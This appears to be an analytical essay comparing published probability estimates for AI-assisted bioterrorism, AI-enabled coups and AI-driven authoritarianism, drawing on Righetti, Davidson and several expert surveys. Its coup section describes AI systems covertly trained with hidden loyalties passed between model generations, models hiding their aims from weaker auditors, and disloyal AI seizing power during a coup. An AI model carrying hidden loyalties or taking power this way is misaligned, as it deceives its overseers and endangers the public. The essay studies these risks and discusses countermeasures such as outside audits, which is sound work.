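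Righetti estimates that the yearly probability of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI gained two abilities. It would enable an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics to make a virus as complex as influenza, and it would help people produce attack plans that a panel of experts judged satisfactory. He treats these abilities as thresholds that a company could test for, the first with a randomised trial.

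In his estimates for three types of people, most of the increase comes from STEM graduates. The last row is the product of the other three and does not account for people who would be stopped.

| | Biologists with a laboratory PhD | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make the virus, now → with AI | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
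| Of those able, number who would try each year, per million | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attempts per year | 0.009 → 0.018 | 0.006 → 0.132 | 0.002 → 0.04 |

These figures add up to about one attempt every 60 years now and one every five years with AI. PhD biologists account for about half of the expected attempts now, while STEM graduates account for about 70% with AI. Righetti estimates that one attack in five would grow into an epidemic, with or without AI. Multiplying the rounded figures doesn't reproduce his results exactly, because he ran a simulation that draws each factor from a range of plausible values.

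In his table, the share of attackers who get stopped is the same with AI as without it, so the whole increase comes from more people having the skill and more of them trying. This is a little surprising in a scenario where AI also helps with planning, though better plans may be part of why he doubles the rate of attempts for everyone except the biologists.

Righetti's 90% range for the present risk is 0.02% to 1.4%. With AI, the range is 0.15% to 13%, so its low end equals his central estimate for the present risk. Expected deaths rise from about 2,000 a year to 14,000 with AI, and to about 50,000 if AI also helped attackers find new dangerous viruses.

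Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave their own estimates. Their medians were lower than his estimates, at 0.1% now and 0.6% with AI. All eleven had just read his detailed argument, so their responses are not an independent check on it, though they were free to reject his factors and mostly didn't.

### Which version to use

GovAI's web page summarizing the report, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, causes some confusion by presenting the 0.1% and 0.6% figures as Righetti's own conclusion. It also gives about 10,000 expected deaths a year, valued at $120 billion, while the full report gives 12,000 additional deaths and about $100 billion.

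GovAI doesn't explain the difference on that page or date either set of figures. The summary is more likely to be left over from an earlier draft than to be a mix-up with the reviewers' medians. The summary and the full report also put different values on a death, and the reviewers' expected deaths rose by only about 6,000 a year, which doesn't fit the summary's 10,000. The estimate to cite as Righetti's is 0.15% to 1.0%, because the full report shows the factors behind it, and the one to cite for his reviewers is 0.1% to 0.6%.

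The choice could affect whether a company classifies the harm as severe. OpenAI's safety framework defines severe harm partly as $100 billion in damage, and Righetti concludes that the scenario with both AI abilities would meet that definition. His central estimate is almost exactly $100 billion, so a modest change in any factor could put it below the threshold.

### How much the factors can bear

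The trial by Hong and colleagues is close to a test of Righetti's first threshold, a gain of 10 percentage points, and mid-2025 models did not reach it. The group with models did 1.4 points worse than the internet-only group. The top of the trial's confidence interval, 2.62 times the internet-only group's 6.6%, would be a gain of about 11 points, so a 10-point gain is only just within the interval. But the participants made a virus other than influenza, and most had not yet finished a degree.

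No trial can measure how many people would attempt an attack. Righetti estimates the rates in his table, which are fractions of one person per million per year, from a few historical cases, comparisons with other kinds of events, and expert judgement. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts biological risk with computer security, where experts can consult decades of records of breaches and software flaws. The base rate of sophisticated modern biological attacks is effectively zero, so panels have to reason about attacks that have never occurred.

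*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, calls calibrating such estimates against real outcomes a key unresolved challenge. Some participants wanted to find out whether language models could replace the experts in these surveys. That would make the surveys cheaper, but the models would have no more attacks to learn from than human experts do.

Righetti acknowledges this problem, noting that Matthew Bunn and John Mueller reached vastly different conclusions about nuclear terrorism using similar models. He put his model online so that readers could change the factors. The model multiplies its factors together, so a reader who thinks people are a tenth as likely to try as he assumes gets a risk of about 0.1% a year with AI, which is lower than his estimate for the present.

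## Tom Davidson's 10% for an AI-enabled coup in the United States

Tom Davidson's estimate for an AI-enabled coup has much less support than Righetti's for bioterrorism. Davidson is a senior research fellow at Forethought, which researches AI strategy. In August 2025, in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, he put the chance of such a coup in the United States at 10% and called the number "very made up". Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which he published that April with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains much more carefully how a coup could happen.

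### How AI could replace the people a coup needs

Officers who overthrow a government often control only a small part of the army, and Davidson uses Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how they succeed. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so most of them side with whoever they expect to win. The plotters capture a radio station, occupy a few important buildings and announce that the generals support them. If nobody contradicts this, soldiers believe it and obey. A tenth of an army can defeat the rest in this way, because the other soldiers have no safe way to find out that they outnumber the plotters. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but even attempts are rare in mature democracies, because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too.

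An elected leader can also seize power gradually, by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists until nobody can check him. Davidson calls this an executive coup. His example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades and had become authoritarian by 2020.

Davidson and his co-authors argue that AI could let generals and elected leaders stage coups without needing human supporters. They mean AI that is far more capable than the systems of 2025, surpasses the best human experts at strategy, weapons design and hacking, and can run robots that replace soldiers. They think such AI could plausibly arrive within five or ten years, and they describe three ways it would make coups easier.

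A leader could openly demand AI that is loyal to him. In one of their scenarios, a country buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival, and the head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which has priority if they conflict. Davidson thinks a robot army that obeyed only the president would violate the intention of the US Constitution, but he isn't confident that the text forbids it.

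Someone without this formal authority, such as the head of an AI company, could build a secret loyalty into AI systems. Suppose the company has replaced most of its engineers with AI systems that obey the chief executive. He tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation passes the loyalty on, until the military buys systems that have it. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims until they can act on them, although Davidson and his co-authors consider such deception basic and easy to discover at present. It would be much harder to discover if the auditors had weaker AI than the company did.

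The last danger is that a few people have sole access to the most capable AI. They could use it to hack an automated army, or to design and build a drone force in automated factories before anyone noticed. They could also ask it how to win elections and weaken the courts. Davidson and his co-authors expect the number of leading AI projects to fall as costs rise, and a government could merge those that remain into one. Sole access would also make the other two methods easier, since a president could get expert advice on persuading the country to accept loyal robots.

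Davidson and his co-authors call the risk "alarmingly high" in the report's conclusion, but they give no probability in the main text. They believe that starting countermeasures immediately could reduce the risk to very low levels. They want AI companies to let outsiders audit models for hidden loyalties, and governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and divide control of it among many people.

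### Where the 10% comes from

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked Davidson to estimate the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States. Davidson answered 10% and said he would give roughly the same probability to an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power for themselves. Filan then asked why the number wasn't higher or lower.

Davidson began with developments he considers fairly likely. He expects a very small number of companies to build superintelligent AI, meaning AI much more capable than any human. Unless the government takes control of how people use it, he expects power to stay with chief executives who face few effective checks. He also thinks those executives will use AI to increase their own influence to some extent.

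He was more doubtful about two further steps. An executive would have to do something egregious, such as ordering a secret loyalty, before the world introduced rules that made it difficult. The plan would then have to work. Davidson suggested 40% for each step:

40% × 40% = 16%

He put this at roughly 10%. He didn't say how he got from one number to the other, but the developments he considers likely aren't certain, and if they had a 60% chance of all happening, the result would be 9.6%. He may also have been rounding a number he had already chosen.

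While explaining this, Davidson began to think that 10% might be too low. Either a company or the government could stage the coup, and he said that perhaps the two probabilities should be added. Both of his doubtful steps describe the company's route. A president who openly demands loyal robots doesn't need to hide anything from auditors, and Davidson gave no separate calculation for that case. If each route had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one succeeding would be between 10% and 20%. It would be 20% only if the two never succeeded in the same circumstances, but they probably overlap a good deal, since both require AI that can replace soldiers and officials.

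Davidson describes several obstacles to the company's route in the same interview. Somebody might test an old copy of the model years later and expose the plot. An army would use hundreds of specialised systems rather than one chatbot, and the conspirators would need to control enough of them. Military contractors would also be looking for sabotage by foreign spies. Davidson thinks the technical step might turn out to be impossible, so the 40% for it is a guess about a problem that nobody has tried to solve. If both steps had a 20% chance, the product would be 4%, and at 50% each it would be 25%.

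Davidson's 10% already allows for some resistance, because his uncertainties include whether the world will impose checks in time. It is therefore a forecast of what will happen, whereas the report warns mainly about what could happen if nobody intervenes.

### What the 10% leaves out

Davidson gave Filan no end date. In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Nathan Labenz summarises Davidson's view as roughly a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years, compared with perhaps 2% without AI, but doesn't name a country. The 30-year period probably comes from Davidson himself, because Labenz was introducing an interview from the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments*, and the chapter list on its page includes a segment on Davidson's estimates for the next 5 and 30 years. It is reasonable to assume that the period also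 applies to the 10% he gave Filan, but he may have been thinking of a different set of countries.

If the two estimates refer to the same event, AI accounts for about four-fifths of the risk. Labenz adds that Davidson thinks the danger is concentrated in the years between AI becoming extremely powerful and governments learning to control it. The risk in those years would then be much higher than if it were spread evenly over three decades.

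The 10% also covers only the United States. Davidson says autocracies such as China and Russia are "at very large risk" of an executive coup because their rulers have already completed at least half the steps, but he gives no number for them. In China, he says, AI might cement the existing system instead of replacing it, so it might be unclear whether to call the result a coup even if we knew exactly what would happen. The probability of an AI-enabled coup somewhere in the world should be well above 10%.

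The 10% also includes coups whose rulers don't last. Davidson finds it easy to imagine a regime that holds on for a very long time, but he puts no probability on this. Clare's 0.3% for lasting dictatorship is lower partly because it requires a regime to entrench itself permanently. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because Clare's estimate isn't limited to coups or to the United States.

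Davidson offers no probability that a coup in the United States would lead to world domination, but he and his co-authors say that the leaders of a coup in the country with the best AI could end up controlling the rest of the world. Davidson doubts that the United States would do this without a coup, because its companies would compete to sell AI abroad, which would keep prices down, and because many powerful Americans value their allies. A dictator could order every company to charge extortionate prices and use the proceeds to dominate other countries. This argument is plausible if America has a large lead, but much weaker if China or anyone else can sell comparable AI.

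Power could also become concentrated without a coup, an outcome that a forecast of coups would not count. Davidson's co-author Hadshar described how in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025. In her scenario, Americans would still vote, but AI systems run by large technology companies would influence which candidates the parties chose. Most people would have no job, so they would vote for whoever promised the best handouts, while a few oligarchs decided foreign policy and investment. Hadshar thinks this arrangement could last even with several rival powers, if AI let them make a permanent agreement to divide the world's resources and then enforced it. She isn't sure that this will be technically possible.

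Most published judgements of this wider danger are given in words, not numbers. 80,000 Hours calls some of the causes "decently likely", including the replacement of human workers by AI and a feedback loop in AI research that gives one developer a large lead. These causes would still have to overcome laws, rivals and public resistance to produce extreme concentration of power, so "decently likely" isn't an estimate of that outcome. Althaus's "perhaps even more than 1%" is closer to a probability, but it concerns control of part of the long-term future by any route.

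### Takeover by people and takeover by AI

Since Davidson gives coups and AI takeover about 10% each, the chance that at least one occurs could be from 10% to 20%. It would be 20% if they excluded each other, but both could happen if a president seized power using AI that he wrongly believed was loyal and the AI later removed him. The AI might instead keep him in office because foreign governments would rather deal with a human, and people could then reasonably disagree about whether a coup or an AI takeover had occurred.

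A coup might also prevent an AI takeover, and participants in an online discussion of the report disagreed about how often. Davidson had argued that coups would deserve much more attention even if they were only a tenth as bad as AI takeover, because so few people work on them. One reader replied that, on that assumption, a human takeover might be good news because it could end the competition between developers that makes AI takeover likely.

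The reader's argument can be put in numbers. Let the loss from an AI takeover be 100 and the loss from a human takeover 10, and suppose that a successful coup removes all further risk of an AI takeover. If the risk without a coup is r, the expected losses are

with a coup: 10

without a coup: 100 × r

The coup is the smaller loss whenever r is above 10%. With Davidson's own estimate for AI takeover, the two are exactly equal.

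The weak point is the assumption that a coup removes the risk of AI takeover. Another participant pointed out that a plotter has to trust AI to seize power for him, and can't ask many humans to supervise it because most of them oppose him. An attempted coup would therefore give disloyal AI an excellent opportunity to take power itself. If the AI did hand power to the plotter, that would suggest it was reliably obedient and that an AI takeover had probably been unlikely anyway. Successful coups would then mostly replace futures in which nobody took over. Another reply was that a coup in one country might not end the race with others. Davidson also rejects the figure of one-tenth, because he has argued that one person ruling the world might be even worse than AI doing so.

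Fear of AI takeover could also deter coups. Filan suggested that an executive who can train a model to hide its loyalty should worry that the model is hiding a different one. Even a 5% chance of this might put off someone who already has a comfortable life. Davidson replied that the company could run tests it had never trained the model to pass. He accepted that a plotter would need to get his AI into the army faster than his competitors, and that a company worried about disloyal AI would hesitate to do that. Widespread confidence in AI's obedience would therefore make an AI takeover less likely but a coup more tempting.

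Many of the same precautions work against both dangers, because an audit for hidden goals can find them whoever put them there. The main conflict Davidson sees is over whether to merge AI development into a single project. A merger might reduce the race between developers and allow more spending on safety, but it would also leave no independent company able to check the project's AI for secret loyalties.

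### Why Davidson ranks coups above biological attacks

Davidson ranks AI-enabled coups as the second most important danger from AI, behind AI takeover and ahead of terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, though he warns that he hasn't thought in depth about the comparison with terrorism. He puts coups ahead of terrorism because very many people want more power, and some of them will control powerful AI as a normal part of their jobs. By contrast, few people want to kill everyone, human extinction is hard to cause with a pathogen, and nearly everybody with power has an interest in building defences.

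These are good reasons to think a coup is more likely than extinction from a biological attack, but they apply less to smaller attacks. Someone can start an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, the death toll in the forecasts for 2028, without wanting or being able to end humanity.

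## Surveys that ask AI experts about both authoritarianism and catastrophe

Davidson's ranking of coups above biological attacks is one person's view. Other researchers have asked panels of AI experts about authoritarianism and mass death. Where the answers allow a comparison, the experts seem about equally worried about the two. But the headline results don't include a probability for a permanent dictatorship or for an engineered pandemic on its own.

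### Catastrophe with slow and rapid AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI in repeated waves. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* summarises the results of wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

The institute asked panel members for the chance of a catastrophe, defined, much as in the 2022 tournament, as the death of over a tenth of humanity within five years. It also asked them to suppose that AI had progressed slowly or rapidly by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

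| Median expert's estimate | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk this century | about 30% | 67% |

The institute describes the difference between the scenarios as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the difference for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

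These are conditional estimates, so the overall probability of an AI catastrophe this century also depends on how likely each scenario is. If rapid progress had a 30% chance and slow progress a 70% chance (invented figures), the result would be

30% × 10% + 70% × 2% = 4.4%

A full calculation would also need an estimate for progress at an intermediate speed. Better AI may not account for the whole gap between 2% and 10%. A world in which AI advances that fast may differ in other ways, for example because rival countries are racing each other, and forecasters may have allowed for this. The institute says only that the scenarios let it "partially identify" the additional risk.

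With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, between the 9% that superforecasters gave and the 20% that experts gave in the 2022 tournament. Subtracting the 10% for AI leaves 5% for everything else. With slow progress, if the 2% for AI is about 30% of the total, the total is about 7%, which again leaves about 5%. These subtractions are crude because medians don't have to add up, but they suggest that the experts don't expect rapid AI progress to do much to prevent other catastrophes, for example by speeding up vaccine development.

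A pandemic could fall on either side of that division. The institute calls the event "AI-related" in one place and "directly caused by AI" in another, and a virus made with a chatbot's help fits the first description better than the second. Some forecasters who attributed most of the risk to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others thought the main non-AI dangers were substantial in themselves. If an expert gives all AI-related catastrophes a 10% probability, their estimate for AI-assisted pandemics on the same scale could be almost anything up to 10%. The institute's biorisk study asked about epidemics directly, though with a far lower death toll.

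In their written reasons, which focused on speed, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into action first. The median expert gave a 62% chance of a smaller AI-driven disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage, by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and members of the public gave 35%.

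Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, and people deliberately weaponising AI ranked lower, alongside transport accidents. But such an event could kill as few as 50 people, and the ranking might be very different for one that kills 800 million. A power grid fault can easily kill 50 people, but it is hard to see how one could kill a tenth of humanity, whereas a pathogen might.

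The panel's median expert and median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. The order didn't count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released the models.

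Cybercrime is the only subject in the wave with a long record of actual losses, and its forecasts differ much less between scenarios. The median expert forecast that losses reported to the FBI in 2031 would be $46 billion with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress, about 1.5 times as much. The ratio for catastrophe is at least five. Catastrophe may depend more on AI than fraud does, but forecasters also have no past cases to base their estimates on.

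### Authoritarian rule in the largest economies

The institute asked how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. China and Russia already are, while the United States, Germany, Japan, Britain, India, France, Italy and Canada are democracies. With no assumption about AI, the median expert and the median superforecaster both expected the number to stay at roughly two. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that four or more would be authoritarian and a 5% chance that five or more would be. Those who gave higher numbers argued that rapid progress strengthens the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression, and makes a wider range of political outcomes possible, mostly less democratic ones.

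"Authoritarian" here is a category in the Democracy Index of the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), a research company. According to Our World in Data's *Democracy Index*, the EIU relies mainly on assessments by its own country experts and also uses surveys of citizens. It scores electoral pluralism, civil liberties, political participation, democratic culture and the functioning of government, and sorts countries into full democracies, flawed democracies, hybrid regimes and authoritarian regimes. A democracy that became a hybrid regime would not count in the panel's forecast. The 25% therefore refers to a much deeper fall than ordinary backsliding, in two large countries within 14 years.

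Recent history gives little support to the experts' 25%. The EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026) reports that democracy stabilised after eight years of decline, and that full democracies and authoritarian states are both extremely stable. According to Democracy Without Borders' summary of the index, the number of full and flawed democracies rose from 77 to 80 in 2025, out of 167 countries and territories. The main exception is the United States, where the EIU finds that democracy has deteriorated since Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. The 25% estimate therefore depends heavily on the argument that AI would break the pattern. That argument is reasonable for AI that outperforms the best humans at everything, but the index covers only 19 years, and no such AI existed in any of them.

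The two probabilities also set a minimum for the average risk in each country, provided that the list of ten economies doesn't change. The expected number of democracies that fall is the chance that at least one falls, plus the chance that at least two fall, plus the chance that at least three fall, and so on. The chance of at least one can't be lower than the chance of at least two, so the expected number is at least

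25% + 25% + 5% = 0.55

or about 7% for each of the eight. If the eight countries had equal and independent chances, 12% each would produce almost exactly the experts' numbers: a 25% chance that at least two fall and a 6% chance that at least three do. It would also mean a 64% chance that at least one falls, which the experts may not have intended.

An average of 7% to 12% is close to Davidson's 10% for an AI-enabled coup in the United States, but the events differ. The panel's event has a fixed date and includes a slow slide into authoritarian rule unrelated to AI, and its probability assumes rapid progress. The average also hides differences among the eight countries. Two countries becoming authoritarian would matter much more to the rest of the world if one were the United States, which has the leading AI companies, than if they were Italy and Canada.

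The forecast is not about a permanent or global regime. The EIU rates countries every year, and a country it rates authoritarian in 2040 could hold free elections a few years later. If exactly five of the ten largest economies were authoritarian, the other five would still provide the kind of outside world that, in Caplan's account, makes totalitarian rulers lose faith.

It might also miss a concentration of power that leaves elections in place, as in Hadshar's scenario. The EIU's experts would probably lower such a country's score, but perhaps not enough to classify it as authoritarian.

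### Rating both dangers by severity

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives expert probabilities for both authoritarianism and catastrophe on a single scale. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The researchers, based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland, recruited 272 experts on AI risk from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025.

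The researchers divided AI risk into 24 categories, and experts rated only those they said they knew about. For each category, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was within five years. They did this once assuming that nobody adds new measures against AI risks ("business as usual"), and once assuming that companies and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts.

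| | Weapons and cyberattacks | Power centralisation |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm by 2030, business as usual | 21.0% | 18.0% |
| 95% confidence interval | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| Catastrophic harm by 2030, pragmatic efforts | 12% | 11% |
| Experts who named it among their top three concerns | 26.8% | 23.5% |

The intervals overlap so much that the study doesn't show which danger the experts think is more likely. Only 84 of the 272 experts claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, and 80 in power centralisation. All the experts were asked the top-three question, whatever their specialty, and these two categories came first and second out of 24. This is fairly good evidence that specialists in AI risk worry about both.

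Both categories are too broad for their probabilities to serve as estimates for a pandemic or a dictatorship. "Weapons and cyberattacks" includes malware, autonomous weapons, and chemical and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones. An AI that helps someone make a pathogen could also count under "dangerous capabilities", a separate category to which the experts gave 21.5%. "Power centralisation" includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and a harm counts as catastrophic if it causes a financial loss of more than $100 billion, so an expert could have been estimating the chance of a ruinous monopoly rather than a dictatorship.

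The scale's column for damage to democracy puts "authoritarian takeover" at the second-highest level and "authoritarian lock-in" or global democratic collapse at the top. The top level for physical harm is more than a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues doubt that the two top levels are equivalent, and suggest that lock-in might be closer to more than 100 million deaths. If so, a political catastrophe could be far worse than a weapons catastrophe at the same level, and comparing 18% with 21% does not show which danger deserves more effort.

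The levels of all these probabilities look too high. Even with pragmatic efforts, the experts gave every one of the 24 categories at least a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2030, including toxic content and AI that works less well for some groups of people. Under business as usual, 18 categories had at least a 10% chance. If those 18 were independent, the chance of avoiding all of them would be at most

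0.9^18 ≈ 15%

so at least one catastrophe would be about 85% likely within five years. Saeri and colleagues warn against this inference, since they didn't ask for a joint probability and the catastrophes are probably correlated. But strong correlation would mean that the experts expected several catastrophes to arrive together or none at all, and it seems more likely that people who have to spread 100 points over five levels simply leave a few in each.

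Wave 9's experts gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2031. Multiplying these gives about a 15% chance of an event from any AI cause by 2031. The Delphi experts gave 21% to weapons and cyberattacks alone, a year earlier and with a much higher threshold for deaths. The Delphi scale counts some harms that Wave 9's event leaves out, such as damage to privacy and democracy, but these are unlikely to explain a high estimate for weapons.

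Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts are not forecasters with a record of accuracy, that people who volunteer for such a study may be unusually worried, and that each expert rated their own specialties, which may be the subjects they worry about most. The experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophic outcomes. Saeri and colleagues also note that estimates are especially hard to calibrate for subjects that lack historical precedents, including power centralisation.

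The experts thought that pragmatic efforts would remove a little over two-fifths of the risk from weapons and slightly less of the risk from power centralisation. One of them called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are also best placed to capture its benefits. Saeri and colleagues didn't say which measures the efforts would include, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies, and their answers don't show how they would rate any particular measure, such as a rule about releasing models.

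### Older surveys of AI researchers

Surveys of AI experts before 2025 asked about both authoritarianism and catastrophe, but less precisely. The best-known result comes from AI Impacts, a research organisation that has surveyed machine-learning researchers several times. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. In autumn 2023, they asked 1,345 of them how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years.

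Of these researchers, 73% thought that AI letting dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, warranted substantial or extreme concern. The same share said this about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. The two most common concerns were false information, such as deepfakes (86%), and the manipulation of public opinion (79%).

The 73% is a share of researchers, not a probability. One researcher may call an engineered pandemic an extreme concern because it would be horrific, despite giving it a 1% chance, and another may say the same of surveillance by dictators because they think it is certain, though only moderately bad. Grace and colleagues say their results can't separate these reasons. The scenario about rulers also doesn't require a new dictatorship, since an existing one could use AI on its own people. The tie at 73% therefore shows that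 researchers in 2023 took both subjects seriously, but it doesn't show which is more likely.

The researchers did answer some questions in probabilities, and their answers show how unstable such numbers can be. Grace and colleagues asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which might or might not include one person's permanent rule over everyone else. The median was 5% when the cause was future AI advances, and 10% when it was human inability to control future AI. On a natural reading, the second event is only one part of the first, so it should be less likely. Different people answered each version, so some of the difference could be chance, but the same gap had appeared in the 2022 survey.

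Wording can have a much larger effect than this. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment from the report on the 2022 tournament, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the organisers asked. Estimates were much lower when people saw examples of the odds of rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less easily swayed. Only 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues invited took part in their survey, which they consider normal for a large survey of experts.

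An earlier survey covers dystopia as well as extinction but doesn't separate them. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote to 135 researchers on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). They asked the researchers to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred and to divide the probability among five scenarios and "other". In three of the scenarios, AI systems with the wrong goals take or gradually gain control. The other two are a war made worse by AI and deliberate misuse of AI.

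The median estimate was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios, and 20% for "other". The medians add up to less than 100% because many respondents gave a low probability to a scenario that a few thought very likely. For each scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more. The means, between 15% and 18% for each of the five, better reflect how the group as a whole divided the probability.

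Misuse covers the harms feared by both sides of the dispute over open weights. It includes a terrorist using AI to make a pathogen that ends humanity and a ruler using AI to impose a dictatorship that nobody could ever remove. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's definition of an existential catastrophe also covers futures in which humanity survives but falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. A respondent who feared only dictators and one who feared only terrorists could therefore have given the same answer.

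Converting the share for misuse into an ordinary probability requires an estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe due to AI. With Ord's estimate of 1 in 10, a share of 15% to 18% gives 1.5% to 1.8%. But Ord's figure is for unaligned AI and may leave out deliberate misuse, while the survey's definition of such a catastrophe is extremely broad. One reader pointed out that it seems to include a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-designed AI would have prevented if one had been built. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have told the respondents so. They advise readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, giving a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (random guesses) to 6 (complete certainty).

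## Putting the estimates on one scale

The published figures for dictatorship and for pandemics cover periods from one year to a thousand. Simple arithmetic can convert them to a common period, though the events they describe still differ. After conversion, Caplan's estimate for a lasting world dictatorship is surprisingly close to the one from 80,000 Hours.

| Who | Event | Period | Condition | Method | Estimate |
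|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dictatorship** | | | | | |
| Caplan | World totalitarian government emerges, then lasts 1,000 years or more | Next 1,000 years | None | Personal judgement | 5% |
| 80,000 Hours, revised | Leader or group entrenches totalitarian rule | About a century | None | Chain | 0.3% |
| Althaus | Totalitarian or fanatical regime controls a substantial part of the future | No end date | None | Personal judgement | "perhaps even more than 1%" |
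| Ord | Existential catastrophe from dystopia or four other dangers | 100 years | None | Personal judgement | 2% for all five |
| Davidson | AI-enabled coup in the United States | Probably 30 years | None | Rough chain | 10% |
| AI expert panel | Four or more of the ten largest economies are authoritarian | In 2040 | Rapid AI progress | Survey | 25% |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm from power centralisation | By 2030 | No new measures | Delphi | 18% |
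| **Pandemics** | | | | | |
| 2008 conference | Engineered pandemic kills everyone | By 2100 | None | Survey | 2% |
| Pamlin and Armstrong | Synthetic biology ends human life or causes permanent collapse | 100 years | None | Judgement from earlier estimates | 0.01% |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie | Existential catastrophe from misuse or accident | 100 years | None | Three rough models | 0.00016% to 2% |
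| Ord | Existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics | 100 years | None | Personal judgement | 3.3% |
| Fodor | Engineered pandemic causes extinction | 100 years | None | Own estimate | 0.0002% |
| 2022 superforecasters | Engineered pathogen leaves fewer than 5,000 people | By 2100 | None | Survey beside a tournament | 0.01% |
| 2022 biorisk experts | Same | By 2100 | None | Same | 1% |
| 46 experts | Human-caused epidemic kills over 100,000 | 2028 | None | Survey | 0.3% |
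| 46 experts | Same | 2028 | AI matches the top virology team | Survey | 1.5% |
| Parry and colleagues' forecasters | Slightly broader event | 2028 | After the laboratory trial | Survey | 0.2% |
| Righetti | Lone attacker or tiny group starts an epidemic | One year | AI without, then with, two new abilities | Chain | 0.15%, then 1.0% |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm from weapons and cyberattacks | By 2030 | No new measures | Delphi | 21% |

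### Converting to a century

If the yearly risk never changes, a probability P over T years becomes 1 − (1 − P)^(100/T) over a century:

0.3% in one year: 1 − 0.997^100 ≈ 26%

1.5% in one year: 1 − 0.985^100 ≈ 78%

10% in 30 years: 1 − 0.9^(100/30) ≈ 30%

1% in 78 years: 1 − 0.99^(100/78) ≈ 1.3%

5% in 1,000 years: 1 − 0.95^(1/10) ≈ 0.5%

The 26% estimate for epidemics is about fifty times the 0.5% estimate for dictatorship, but that doesn't make epidemics fifty times as dangerous. The epidemic might kill 100,000 people, while the dictatorship would rule billions for a thousand years.

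The 26% is also less reliable than the 0.3% it comes from. The experts estimated the risk for 2028 alone, and nobody asked them to assume it would stay the same for a century. They expected AI to reach the virology milestone years later than it did, so they are unlikely to have thought the risk was constant. Conversion also magnifies disagreement among experts. In the later survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1% a year, which becomes 0.5% to 63% over a century.

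Caplan's 0.5% a century and the 0.3% from 80,000 Hours are close mostly by accident. Caplan's figure spreads a total risk of 5% evenly over ten centuries. If all of that risk fell in the century when advanced AI arrives, the figure for that century would be 5%, about seventeen times the 80,000 Hours estimate. If tyranny can come only after countries have slowly merged, as Caplan thinks, the risk in the coming century is close to zero. Before 80,000 Hours raised its estimate a hundredfold, Caplan's 0.5% would have been about 170 times as high.

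Davidson's 10% has the same problem. He thinks the danger is concentrated in the years before governments learn to control powerful AI, so scaling his estimate up to 30% a century assumes that they never learn to.

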